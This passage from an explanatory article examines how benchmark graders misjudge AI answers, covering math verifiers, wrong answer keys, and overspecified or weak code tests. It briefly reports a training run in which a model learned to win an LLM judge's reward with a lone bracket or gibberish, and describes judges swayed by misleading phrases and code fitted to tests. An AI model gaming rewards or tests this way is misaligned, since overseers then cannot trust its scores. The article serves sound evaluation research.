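| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

On general science, two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers. VERL, which mostly compares text, did worst on every dataset. The checkers also had lower recall on answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers are often more complex. In one example, the key was C(*n*, 4), the number of ways to choose four things from *n*, and the checker rejected the equivalent *n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)/24.

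Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on general science. As with the counterexample verifiers, *f* can be higher than the share of acceptances that are wrong. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.99 accepts about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, so *f* is about 3.5%.

For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a smaller DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They collected 226,000 boxed answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected, and had two language models review each one. Both models judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with the models on all but one.

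The 38% is a share of the *rejected* responses, although the abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. The model gave about a million responses, so if nearly all of those outside the 226,000 were correct and accepted, the false-rejection rate was about 10%, and it was higher if many of them were wrong. This is roughly in line with what Huang and colleagues found on mathematics.

Wording was the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. The key "any odd number of participants" did not match "odd", and the interval (−∞, −5) did not match *k* < −5. Some of the listed cases are debatable, such as 1.3% for a key of 1.27%. A looser checker would accept that answer, but whether that is correct depends on how much precision the question required.

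Graders still reject correct answers from current models. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review 308 cases from six benchmarks in which the evaluation had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The physicists attributed only 19 to the model. In 95 cases, the question and key were sound, but the grader had rejected a correct answer. One problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), and the key was √6*P*/18. These are equal, but PHYBench's grader, which measures how much one expression must change to become the other, gave the answer a score of zero.

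These proportions do not apply to all of the model's answers, because on four of the benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had failed. A very strong model makes few real mistakes on such questions, so faults in the benchmark and the grader cause most of the failures.

### Adding a model as a second judge

Language-model checkers accept many equivalent answers that rule-based checkers reject. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on 2,000 human-labelled answers, half of them correct. The rule-based checker Math-Verify was right on 85.6% of the numerical answers but only 51.6% of the answers in words, little better than guessing. The language model gpt-oss-120b was right on 98.0% of the numerical answers and 91.4% of those in words.

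A common arrangement keeps the rules and asks a model for a second opinion only when they reject an answer. An answer then passes if either judge accepts it. If the model accepts a share *s*₂ of the correct answers that the rules rejected, and a share *f*₂ of the wrong ones, the combined rates are

*s* + (1 − *s*)*s*₂ and *f* + (1 − *f*)*f*₂

A second judge that reviews only the answers the rules reject can accept correct answers that the rules missed. It cannot undo the rules' false acceptances, and each wrong answer it approves adds another.

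The size of the tradeoff depends on the judge. The counts below, scaled to 1,000 correct answers, come from the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report for the Skywork-OR1 dataset.

| Judges | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 877 | 11 |
| with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 903 | 44 |
| with general-verifier | 976 | 20 |
| with xVerify-3B-Ia | 958 | 11 |

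The small general-purpose DeepSeek model recovered 26 correct answers but also accepted 33 more wrong ones. The other two judges, which their developers had trained for verification, did much better on this tradeoff, and xVerify's false acceptances did not measurably increase. The index *J* = *s* − *f* is one way to compare such tradeoffs.

Unusual answers can make this trade-off much worse. Huang and colleagues gave the judges answers with no mathematical content, such as a single bracket or an assurance that the answer was correct. General-verifier, which had rescued the most answers, accepted 22% of those that opened with a misleading phrase, while xVerify accepted 0.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. In a training experiment that used another judge as the reward, a model learned to answer with a single "{"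 or long strings of gibberish.

Some answers are hard to judge even without such tricks. For a harder version of their benchmark, Yan and colleagues chose 1,000 answers on which five models had split three to two. Human annotators found 709 of them wrong. GPT-4o judged 72.6% correctly, but a program that always returned FAIL would have scored 70.9%. The researchers also noticed that larger models accepted wrong answers more often.

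### When the key is wrong

All these methods require a correct key. If the key is wrong, even a perfect comparison rejects every correct answer and accepts any answer that repeats the mistake. For that question *s* is zero, and neither better parsing nor a second judge that relies on the key can raise it. The studies by Huang and by Xu do not count such cases as false rejections, because they also judged answers against the key.

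Liang Yue and Eric Vance looked for wrong keys in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

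One multiple-choice question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what the import subtracts from net exports. A better checker could not have prevented the error in the key, because multiple-choice questions need almost no normalisation or parsing.

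The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions tested, but this is a minimum. An earlier expert review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had corrected 85 keys in the same set. All 12 models gave the same answer, different from the original key, on only 34 of those questions, so this check missed the other 51. The review estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain some error, including unclear wording, and found a wrong key in 30% of a sample of virology questions. It also suggested that models which match a wrong key may have memorised it from their training data, in which case they score points for having seen the test.

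Some keys are right under one reading of the question and wrong under another. In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues attributed 194 of the 308 cases to the benchmarks themselves, a category that includes wrong keys as well as ambiguous or incomplete questions. One question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two standard conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The key can hold only one of these energies, so changing it would only have made the checker reject the other defensible answer. The physicists instead repaired the question by stating the convention.

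## Test suites for code and the correct programs they reject

A stored answer key is of little use for grading code, because two correct programs may not share a single line. Harnesses instead run the code and check what it does, as with the three tests written for the second-largest-number task. Benchmarks built from real software, however, mostly reuse tests that developers wrote for their own purposes, and these tests reject many correct programs.

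### How a patch becomes a verdict

*SWE-bench* (2023) takes its tasks from the software development site GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in *issues*. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a *pull request*, which contains the changed code and often new tests for it. The benchmark's builders started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Further filtering left 2,294 tasks.

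One of these tasks, django-16667, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue reports that a form field for dates crashes when someone submits a very large year, month or day. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It edits the code, and its edits form a patch, which is the candidate. The harness then grades the patch:

1. It applies the patch to the original code and adds the tests from the pull request.
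2. It runs the *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the original code and pass with the developer's own fix. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
3. It runs the *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the developer's fix. They are regression tests, which check that the patch has not broken anything else.
4. It works out from the printed log which tests passed, and returns PASS only if all of them did.

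The benchmark hides both groups of tests from the model.

Faults in the harness can fail a correct patch at any of these steps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes several that were fixed in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind with 731 public tasks. The old harness could not add the hidden tests if the model had edited one of the same files, and two models lost 44 runs this way. On small test files, it sometimes launched as many as 128 parallel processes and crashed with the message "no tests ran". The program that read the log also cut off test names at the first bracket. Such faults are easier to repair than a test that requires the wrong thing, because maintainers can fix them without deciding what a correct patch is.

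### Why inherited tests are often too strict

SWE-bench admits a task only if the original code fails at least one test that the developer's fix passes. This shows that a patch can pass the tests and that the unchanged code fails them, but it doesn't show that every correct patch passes, because the developer's fix is the only correct patch tried.

Developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out. They know how their own fix works and have no reason to allow for fixes that nobody has proposed, so their tests are often overspecified, meaning that they require details the specification leaves open.

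*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) discusses the Django task as an example. Its test requires the form field to return exactly the string "0-0-0" for an oversized date, but resolving the issue only requires stopping the crash. For other invalid dates, the field already returns whatever the user submitted. A patch that does the same for oversized dates stops the crash and is consistent with the existing code, but it fails the test.

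OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives another example, pylint-4551. The task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file imports that function by name. If a patch draws the right diagrams but has no function with that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run.

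The original code has no `get_annotation` either, so it fails in the same way. The tests met the fail-to-pass condition because of this missing name, regardless of what the diagrams looked like. *SWE-Factory* (2025) calls this pattern "error2pass" and recommends excluding such tasks from benchmarks because they can make models look less capable than they are.

Other tests cover work that the model was never asked to do. The pull request behind sympy-18199 resolved three issues about one mathematical function, but the task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. *PAIChecker* (2026) reports a mismatch between the pull request and the issue in 68 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had already screened. In 12 of the 68, the pull request resolved several issues but the task specified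 only one.

### Tests generated from a reference program

A benchmark can avoid inherited tests by generating its own. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) give the model a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. The model must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 originals range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The projects' existing tests are mostly unsuitable because they call functions inside the original code that a rewritten program may not have.

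An agent therefore wrote most of the tests. It ran the original program on many inputs and recorded the results, such as printed text or new files, as the expected behaviour. A test stayed in the suite only if the original program passed it every time and a dummy program failed it. A separate checker flagged weak tests for revision, including those that checked only whether the program exited without an error. The checker cut the average share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted the tests that it still passed. The final suites have a median of 770 tests per task.

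These checks also involve one right program and one wrong one, so they don't prevent overspecification by themselves. ProgramBench prevents it by giving the model access to the original program. If a test required "0-0-0" for an oversized date, the model could discover this by entering such a date. The original program is part of the specification, and Yang and colleagues deliberately include any consistent behaviour a user can observe, down to the eighth decimal place. They also looked for programs whose output might depend on details such as rounding, which a faithful rewrite could get slightly wrong. They found five, and saw no tests of such details in those programs' suites.

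A model still has to think of the right inputs to try. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so some tests may cover unusual cases that are hard to find without it. Yang and colleagues treat this as part of the task's difficulty, which is reasonable when being correct means matching one particular program, including its bugs. The method would not work for SWE-bench, where the only program the model can run is the one with the bug.

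### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. In 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded tasks on a single objection, which it acknowledged was a harsh criterion, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

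In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. As in the physics audit, choosing tasks that a model often failed inflates the share of flawed ones, so the 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 16% is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in this way.

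Most of the flaws would cause false rejections. About 49 tasks had tests that enforced implementation details, as in pylint-4551, and about 26 had tests for functionality that the description didn't mention, as in sympy-18199. The remaining seven or so had other problems.

Models did pass some of these tests, apparently helped by memorized training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. An overspecified test can therefore accept a patch from a model that has seen the original fix and reject an equally good patch from a model that has not. The share of correct patches that pass, *s*, then depends partly on each model's training data.

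OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks add written requirements to the issue. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, using an automated filter to pick out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. In one review, agents with access to the code examined these tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. In another, five engineers reviewed each task, and their labels marked 249 as broken. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

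The two results, 27.4% and 34.1%, are shares of all 731 tasks, so they are comparable with the 16% from February but not with the 59.4%. They also include more than false rejections, since for 9.4% of the tasks the label that the engineers chose most often was for tests that check too little. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks although at least 27.4% were broken, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. Such tests help explain how.

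Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall pass rate. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, audited and repaired the test suites, then regraded 1,890 programs. The repairs changed 83 verdicts from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The pass rate barely changed, although 170 of the original verdicts (9%) were wrong by the standard of the repaired suites.

### Detecting overspecified tests with two models

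Expert reviews are expensive, and OpenAI's covered only some of the tasks in each benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu instead had language models rate every task. The models had to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the specification, but write correct fixes without seeing the tests or the original fix. They then scored, from 1 to 4, whether all such fixes would pass the fail-to-pass tests. This score is called the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. The examples below come from the instructions to the models.

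| Score | What the tests require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the specification describes | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty. |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | 2.5 rounds the wrong way, and the test also checks −2.5. |
| 3 | One visible result where several would be valid | The issue asks for a clear error message, and the test requires exact wording. |
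| 4 | The way the original fix works | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects "?". |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately rated each task from its specification and tests, without access to the original fix or the rest of the code. The lower of the two scores counted, so a task was flagged as overspecified only if both models gave it a 3 or 4.

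To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be either overspecified or fair. The overspecified tasks came from two human audits. The fair ones had tests that all three of OpenAI's annotators had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified had passed with differing patches. On 206 tasks set aside for the final measurement, the judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fair ones (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have caught five more overspecified tasks but wrongly flagged 17 fair ones.

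Even the four wrong flags may point to real problems with the tests. In each case, both judges named a specific choice, such as the order of a list, that the tests required but the specification left open. Nearly all the top submissions happened to make that choice. An overspecified test does no harm while every model's patches meet the extra requirement, but it can reject correct patches from a new model that don't.

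The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). If the error rates above held for all of SWE-bench Verified, missed tasks and wrong flags would nearly cancel, and the true share would be between 21% and 23%. But the validation tasks were all clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown. The SWE-Bench Pro figure is less certain because the judges' recall was 78% there, against 97% on SWE-bench tasks, and because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from that benchmark that they knew to be fair.

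On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. Some of this gap arises because the judges flagged harder tasks more often. But among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. The gap was similar for longer tasks. This is consistent with the tests rejecting correct patches, but the judges might also have noticed something else that makes a task hard.

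### Does relaxing a test let wrong patches in?

Aggarwal and Hu next changed the tests and regraded patches that had failed. They collected 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions, each of which had failed fail-to-pass tests on a flagged task but no regression tests. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 either loosened the tests only where the specification left room or declined to change them if it judged them fair. Aggarwal and Hu accepted the new tests if the original code still failed, the developer's fix passed, and patches that had passed before still passed.

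Any weaker test will pass more patches, whether or not the original test was fair, so they needed a comparison. They took 79 tasks whose tests neither judge had flagged as unfair and had the model loosen one requirement in each.

| | Flagged tasks | Unflagged tasks, loosening required |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 79 |
| Tasks with accepted new tests | 93 | 76 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 417 |
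| Share that passed the new tests | 61% | 29% |
| Tasks on which no patch passed | 22 | 60 |

Some of the patches that now passed were clearly correct. The issue django-11790 is a request to restore the length limit in a login form's HTML. The original test required the program to store the limit as the number 255. A patch that stored it as the text "255" failed, although it produced the same HTML. After the change, 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed.

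Relaxing a test can also let wrong patches pass. Of the 120 patches that passed on unflagged tasks, 96 came from five tasks. On the other 74 tasks, 8% of the patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of the five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered.

Subtracting the 29% from the 61% does not give the share of correct patches, because the model was asked to remove different kinds of requirements in the two groups. On unflagged tasks, it had to remove a requirement that both judges considered fair, so wrong patches were likely to pass. On flagged tasks, it was supposed to remove only requirements that the specification didn't support. When the model was free to decline and did not see the judges' findings, it changed none of the 79 unflagged tasks but relaxed 82 of the 108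 flagged ones, and 49% of the failed patches then passed. Its agreement with the judges is less independent than it looks, because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges.

The relaxed tests can also be too loose. The change requested in the issue behind pylint-4661 is to follow a standard that puts the program's data under `~/.local/share`. The original test required a cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed. The relaxed test accepts almost any full path that contains the word "pylint", so it passes patches that use the location named in the issue. But it would also pass a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which has no basis in the issue. The researchers' checks would not catch this, because the new tests had to reject only one wrong program, the unfixed code.

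The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these patches that the original tests wrongly rejected. Relaxing a test raises *s* but can also raise *f*, the share of wrong patches that pass. To find out how much *f* rose, someone would have to judge a random sample of the patches that newly passed.

### Proving a false rejection with another fix

When a patch fails, either the patch or the test may be at fault. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by writing new patches designed to expose strict tests. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in the SWE-bench format, one assertion (a single check within a test) at a time.

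Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol first rated whether each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests could reject a correct patch. If either model flagged an assertion, agents wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the developer's fix in the detail the assertion checks. In moto-4846, for example, the issue specifies the kind of error to raise when someone removes a permission that doesn't exist. The test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which isn't in the issue. The witnesses raised the right kind of error with a different message, and the test rejected them.

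The researchers recorded a false rejection only if the tests rejected a fix, called a witness, that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue. When the two models disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's witness and they debated the case. In the end, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix, though one of the two models disputed 128 of these verdicts.

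Running a witness proves that the tests reject that patch, but not that the patch is correct. Other tests give some evidence of correctness, since 98% of the witnesses passed every regression test and 92% also passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no suspect assertion. Whether the disputed detail was really open is a judgement. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Both considered the detail open for 33 of 45 suspect assertions. In a comparison group of 30 assertions, one considered it open for 3 and the other for 1. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high.

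It is sometimes unclear whether a test goes beyond the issue. The issue in MONAI-2454 describes a function that mishandles arrays with no dimensions, and the test also calls the function on the plain number 5. One model judged the number to be outside the issue's scope. The other judged it to be within scope because the issue traces the bug to its cause and demonstrates it with a plain number, so a fix that leaves numbers broken has not resolved the issue.

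The audit also shows why a benchmark's hard tasks don't represent the whole benchmark. In a set of 512 tasks, the researchers counted those with a test that rejected correct fixes, leaving out tasks they later repaired. The counted tasks made up 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. OpenAI's 138 tasks were also a selection of hard tasks.

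### Adding the missing requirement

Zhang, Xu and colleagues usually left the tests alone and added the missing requirement to the issue. This cannot let more wrong patches through, because the tests stay the same. After they added the error message to moto-4846, the small model solved it in seven of eight attempts, up from none. Across 154 repaired tasks, it gained an average of 2.1 successes out of eight, while 92 unchanged tasks showed no gain when measured again. This is further evidence that the missing details had caused many of the failures, though some of the gain may have come from hints in the added requirements. In one task, the added requirement had to name a function, which told the model where to make the change.

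Dan and colleagues applied the same remedy to SWE-Bench Pro. To check each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix wrote a solution from the edited instructions. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Unstated requirements were the main defect in 141 tasks, and the team repaired 119 of them. It discarded the other 22, some because their tests checked how the developer had written the fix, and stating that requirement would have given away the solution.

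## Wrong programs that pass the tests

Adding a missing requirement to an issue helps correct patches pass, but it doesn't stop wrong patches from passing. Passing a test suite shows only that a program is correct on the tested inputs, which is how a program that mishandles repeated values passed all three tests for finding the second-largest number. For any finite set of tests, someone could write a program that prints stored answers for the tested inputs and 0 for everything else. Testing works in practice because people rarely write such programs, and because a program that handles well-chosen inputs correctly usually handles similar ones correctly too. A test suite is weak if it checks less than the specification requires.

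### Two gaps between three sets

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of behaviour to describe the problem, each contained in the next. In the table below, the middle column gives the paper's definitions and the last column applies them to the second-largest task.

| Set | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Behaviour the tests check | The right output for three lines |
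| Prompt | Behaviour the task requires | The right output for every permitted line |
| Reference | Everything the reference solution does | Also printing "none" for "5 5", a line the task rules out |

False acceptances come from the gap between the first two sets, which contains requirements that no test checks. For example, a program that prints 5 for "5 5 3" breaks one of these requirements. The gap between the last two sets contains choices that the reference solution happens to make but the task does not require. A new test that required "none" for "5 5" would be unfair because it would enforce one of those choices. Anyone who strengthens a test suite therefore has to cover more of the requirements without enforcing the reference solution's choices.

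The nesting is an assumption, and overspecified tests break it.

### More tests for HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to close the first gap in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They raised the average number of tests per task in HumanEval, the benchmark of short Python functions, from 9.6 to 764.1. ChatGPT read each reference solution and suggested difficult inputs. A program then made many variations of these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discarded any the task did not permit. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

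In one task, the program must return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. It passed the original tests because the elements happened to come out in the right order, but it failed a new test in which they did not.

With the larger suites, called HumanEval+, the largest drop in models' scores ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. The choice of tests mattered more than their number, since a reduced version with an average of 16.1 tests per task was almost as effective as the full one.

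Failing an added test does not prove that a program is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions contained errors. They also cite an inspection of answers to MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, that had passed the original tests but failed extended ones. Only about half of those answers were wrong.

### Three ways to find wrong patches

Aggarwal and Hu point out that, in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, one wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. But someone has to establish that the patch is wrong, and three projects have done this in different ways.

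*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for each task from the issue, the code and the original tests. Two of the researchers reviewed each case in which a patch and the developer's fix behaved differently on a new test. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, and the original test had values missing from both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then differed in length. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only *x* had missing values. On the 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where UTBoost found weak tests, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. UTBoost's total of 345 wrong patches across two versions of SWE-bench also includes patches that had passed only because the program that read the test logs missed some results.

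In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used PatchDiff, which starts from the patch instead of the task. They gave a model an agent's patch and the developer's fix, and asked for a test that one would pass and the other would fail. They found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches from three agents. They then examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, so a difference from the developer's fix is weak evidence of an error.

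One of the clear errors involved the algebra library SymPy, which in one mode reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The developer fixed the faulty check, but the agent's patch turned it off in that mode, so SymPy also stopped reporting coordinates that really were imaginary.

Wang and colleagues also used a simpler method, running the rest of each project's tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. About 7.8% of the passing patches broke something that those existing tests covered. Combining both methods, they estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, counting every undecided case as not wrong. Counting all of those cases as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%.

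*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author as UTBoost, builds a stronger test suite for each task rather than reviewing patches one by one. In the first stage, GPT-5 writes new tests, loosens any that depend on details of the developer's fix, and adds tests for nearby code that no test has run. In the second stage, a model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and GPT-5 writes tests that reject them.

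The second stage, which used deliberately wrong patches, improved the tests much more than the extra coverage did. The first draft of the new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not run raised this to 198, and the second stage raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects.

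| Method | What it generates | When a patch counts as wrong | Share of passing patches judged wrong on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | Extra tests for each task | It differs from the developer's fix, and reviewers blame weak tests | 1.0% |
| PatchDiff | Tests that separate one patch from the developer's fix | Reviewers find it certainly wrong | About 11%, estimated from a sample |
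| SWE-ABS | A stronger suite for each task | It fails any added test | 19.8% |

The UTBoost and SWE-ABS figures cover the same 11,041 patches, from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, so the difference between them, about twentyfold, comes from the choice of method alone. Under the SWE-ABS suites, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

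Some of these rejections may be unfair. Yu and colleagues inspected the new suites for all 500 tasks and corrected 53, or 10.6%, that required details of the developer's fix. They call this a false-negative rate, but it does not measure the share of correct patches that the suites reject. Even their main example is debatable. The issue is a request for Django to pass a database password through an environment variable. An added test uses a numeric password, and 25 patches fail it because they do not convert the number to text. The researchers' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so the test may belong to the second gap.

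### How TestJack refutes a candidate

TestJack tries to stay out of the second gap by using the prompt and the reference solution for different purposes. Tests written from the prompt alone may contain wrong expected results. Tests written from the reference alone may enforce its incidental choices. TestJack therefore takes the requirements from the prompt and uses the reference only to check the expected results. Two agents carry out the audit of each passing candidate. The first agent does most of the work:

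1. It sets up three copies of the repository: one unpatched, one with the reference solution and one with the candidate.
2. It splits the prompt into separate requirements. For each one, it records whether the benchmark's tests cover it and whether the candidate implements it.
3. It searches the candidate for likely faults, such as branches that the tests never run or constants that match values in the tests.
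4. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the candidate.

The second agent then reviews each test, using only the prompt to decide what the task requires. It discards any test that requires something else, even if the reference solution passes. If the candidate fails any remaining test, it is refuted, and anyone can rerun that test.

Examining a candidate's code can reveal faults that are hard to anticipate. One task is to write a new way to store browser cookies, including those marked "Secure", which may be sent only over an encrypted connection. The benchmark tests that the program can import ordinary cookies and, separately, that it doesn't send a Secure cookie with an unencrypted request. One candidate passed both tests but lost the Secure mark during import, so it would send imported Secure cookies unencrypted.

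Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing candidates from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%), which lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The last column of the table gives *f*, the share of wrong candidates that passed, calculated from their counts assuming that the audit was right and that every failing candidate was wrong.

| Benchmark | Passing candidates | Refuted | Pass rate before and after | *f* |
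|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% | 27% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% | 25% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% | 23% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refuted candidates. Its makers wrote its 113 tasks and their tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests. The SWE-Marathon figures come from only two tasks.

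The refuted share varies widely across benchmarks, but *f* is close to a quarter on all of them. SWE-bench Verified has a low refuted share mainly because most of its candidates were correct, and its tests seem no better than the other benchmarks' tests at catching wrong candidates. The true values of *f* would be higher if some failing candidates were correct.

### How reliable are the refutations?

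The 33.2% pass rate is only partly corrected, because TestJack audits only candidates that passed, and a correct candidate that failed an overspecified test still counts as a failure. On SWE-bench Verified, where Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the tasks as overspecified, correcting such failures could raise the pass rate substantially.

The refutations also rely on a model's reading of the prompt. Yao and colleagues do not measure the audit's accuracy against human judgements, but they compare it with a cheaper version of TestJack. This version writes some tests before looking at any candidate, audits up to three candidates per task, and runs every accepted test on all the other candidates. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it cost 85% less and refuted 1,863 candidates, against 1,265 for the full audit. The two versions agreed on only about 916 refutations.

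The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to prompts that leave a requirement unclear. In one task, a program monitors a website and reports a recovery after two successful checks in a row. The reference solution resets its count of successes before it reports the recovery, so it reports a count of 0. All seven audited candidates reported 2. The prompt does not specify when to reset the count, so a test that requires 0 is unfair.

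If the prompt does not state a requirement and most models skip it, TestJack attributes the fault to the prompt and does not count the candidates as refuted on that basis. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks had unclear prompts. However, the researchers acknowledge that the rule can also excuse a mistake that most models make. Models may understand an unstated requirement and still skip it because tests have never rewarded meeting it.

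Unclear prompts may not explain all of the disagreement. The full audit searches each candidate separately, so it can find a fault in one candidate and miss the same fault in another. The version that runs every test on every candidate avoids this inconsistency, so some of its extra refutations could be correct, in which case 1,545 is too low.

Errors in the reference solution can also hide wrong candidates. If the reference does not meet a requirement, it fails any valid test of that requirement, and TestJack discards the test. Every candidate with the same omission then survives the audit.

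### Oversights and programs fitted to the tests

Some refuted candidates miss a requirement, and others seem to satisfy only what the tests check. In one example of the first kind, a music server had to record all the image files belonging to each album, and the prompt explicitly required a new database column for them. The only test that counted checked whether a folder scan found the file `cover.jpg`. The candidate found the file but never created the column, so the server could not store the result. The project already had tests that fail on this candidate with the message "no such column", but the benchmark did not run them.

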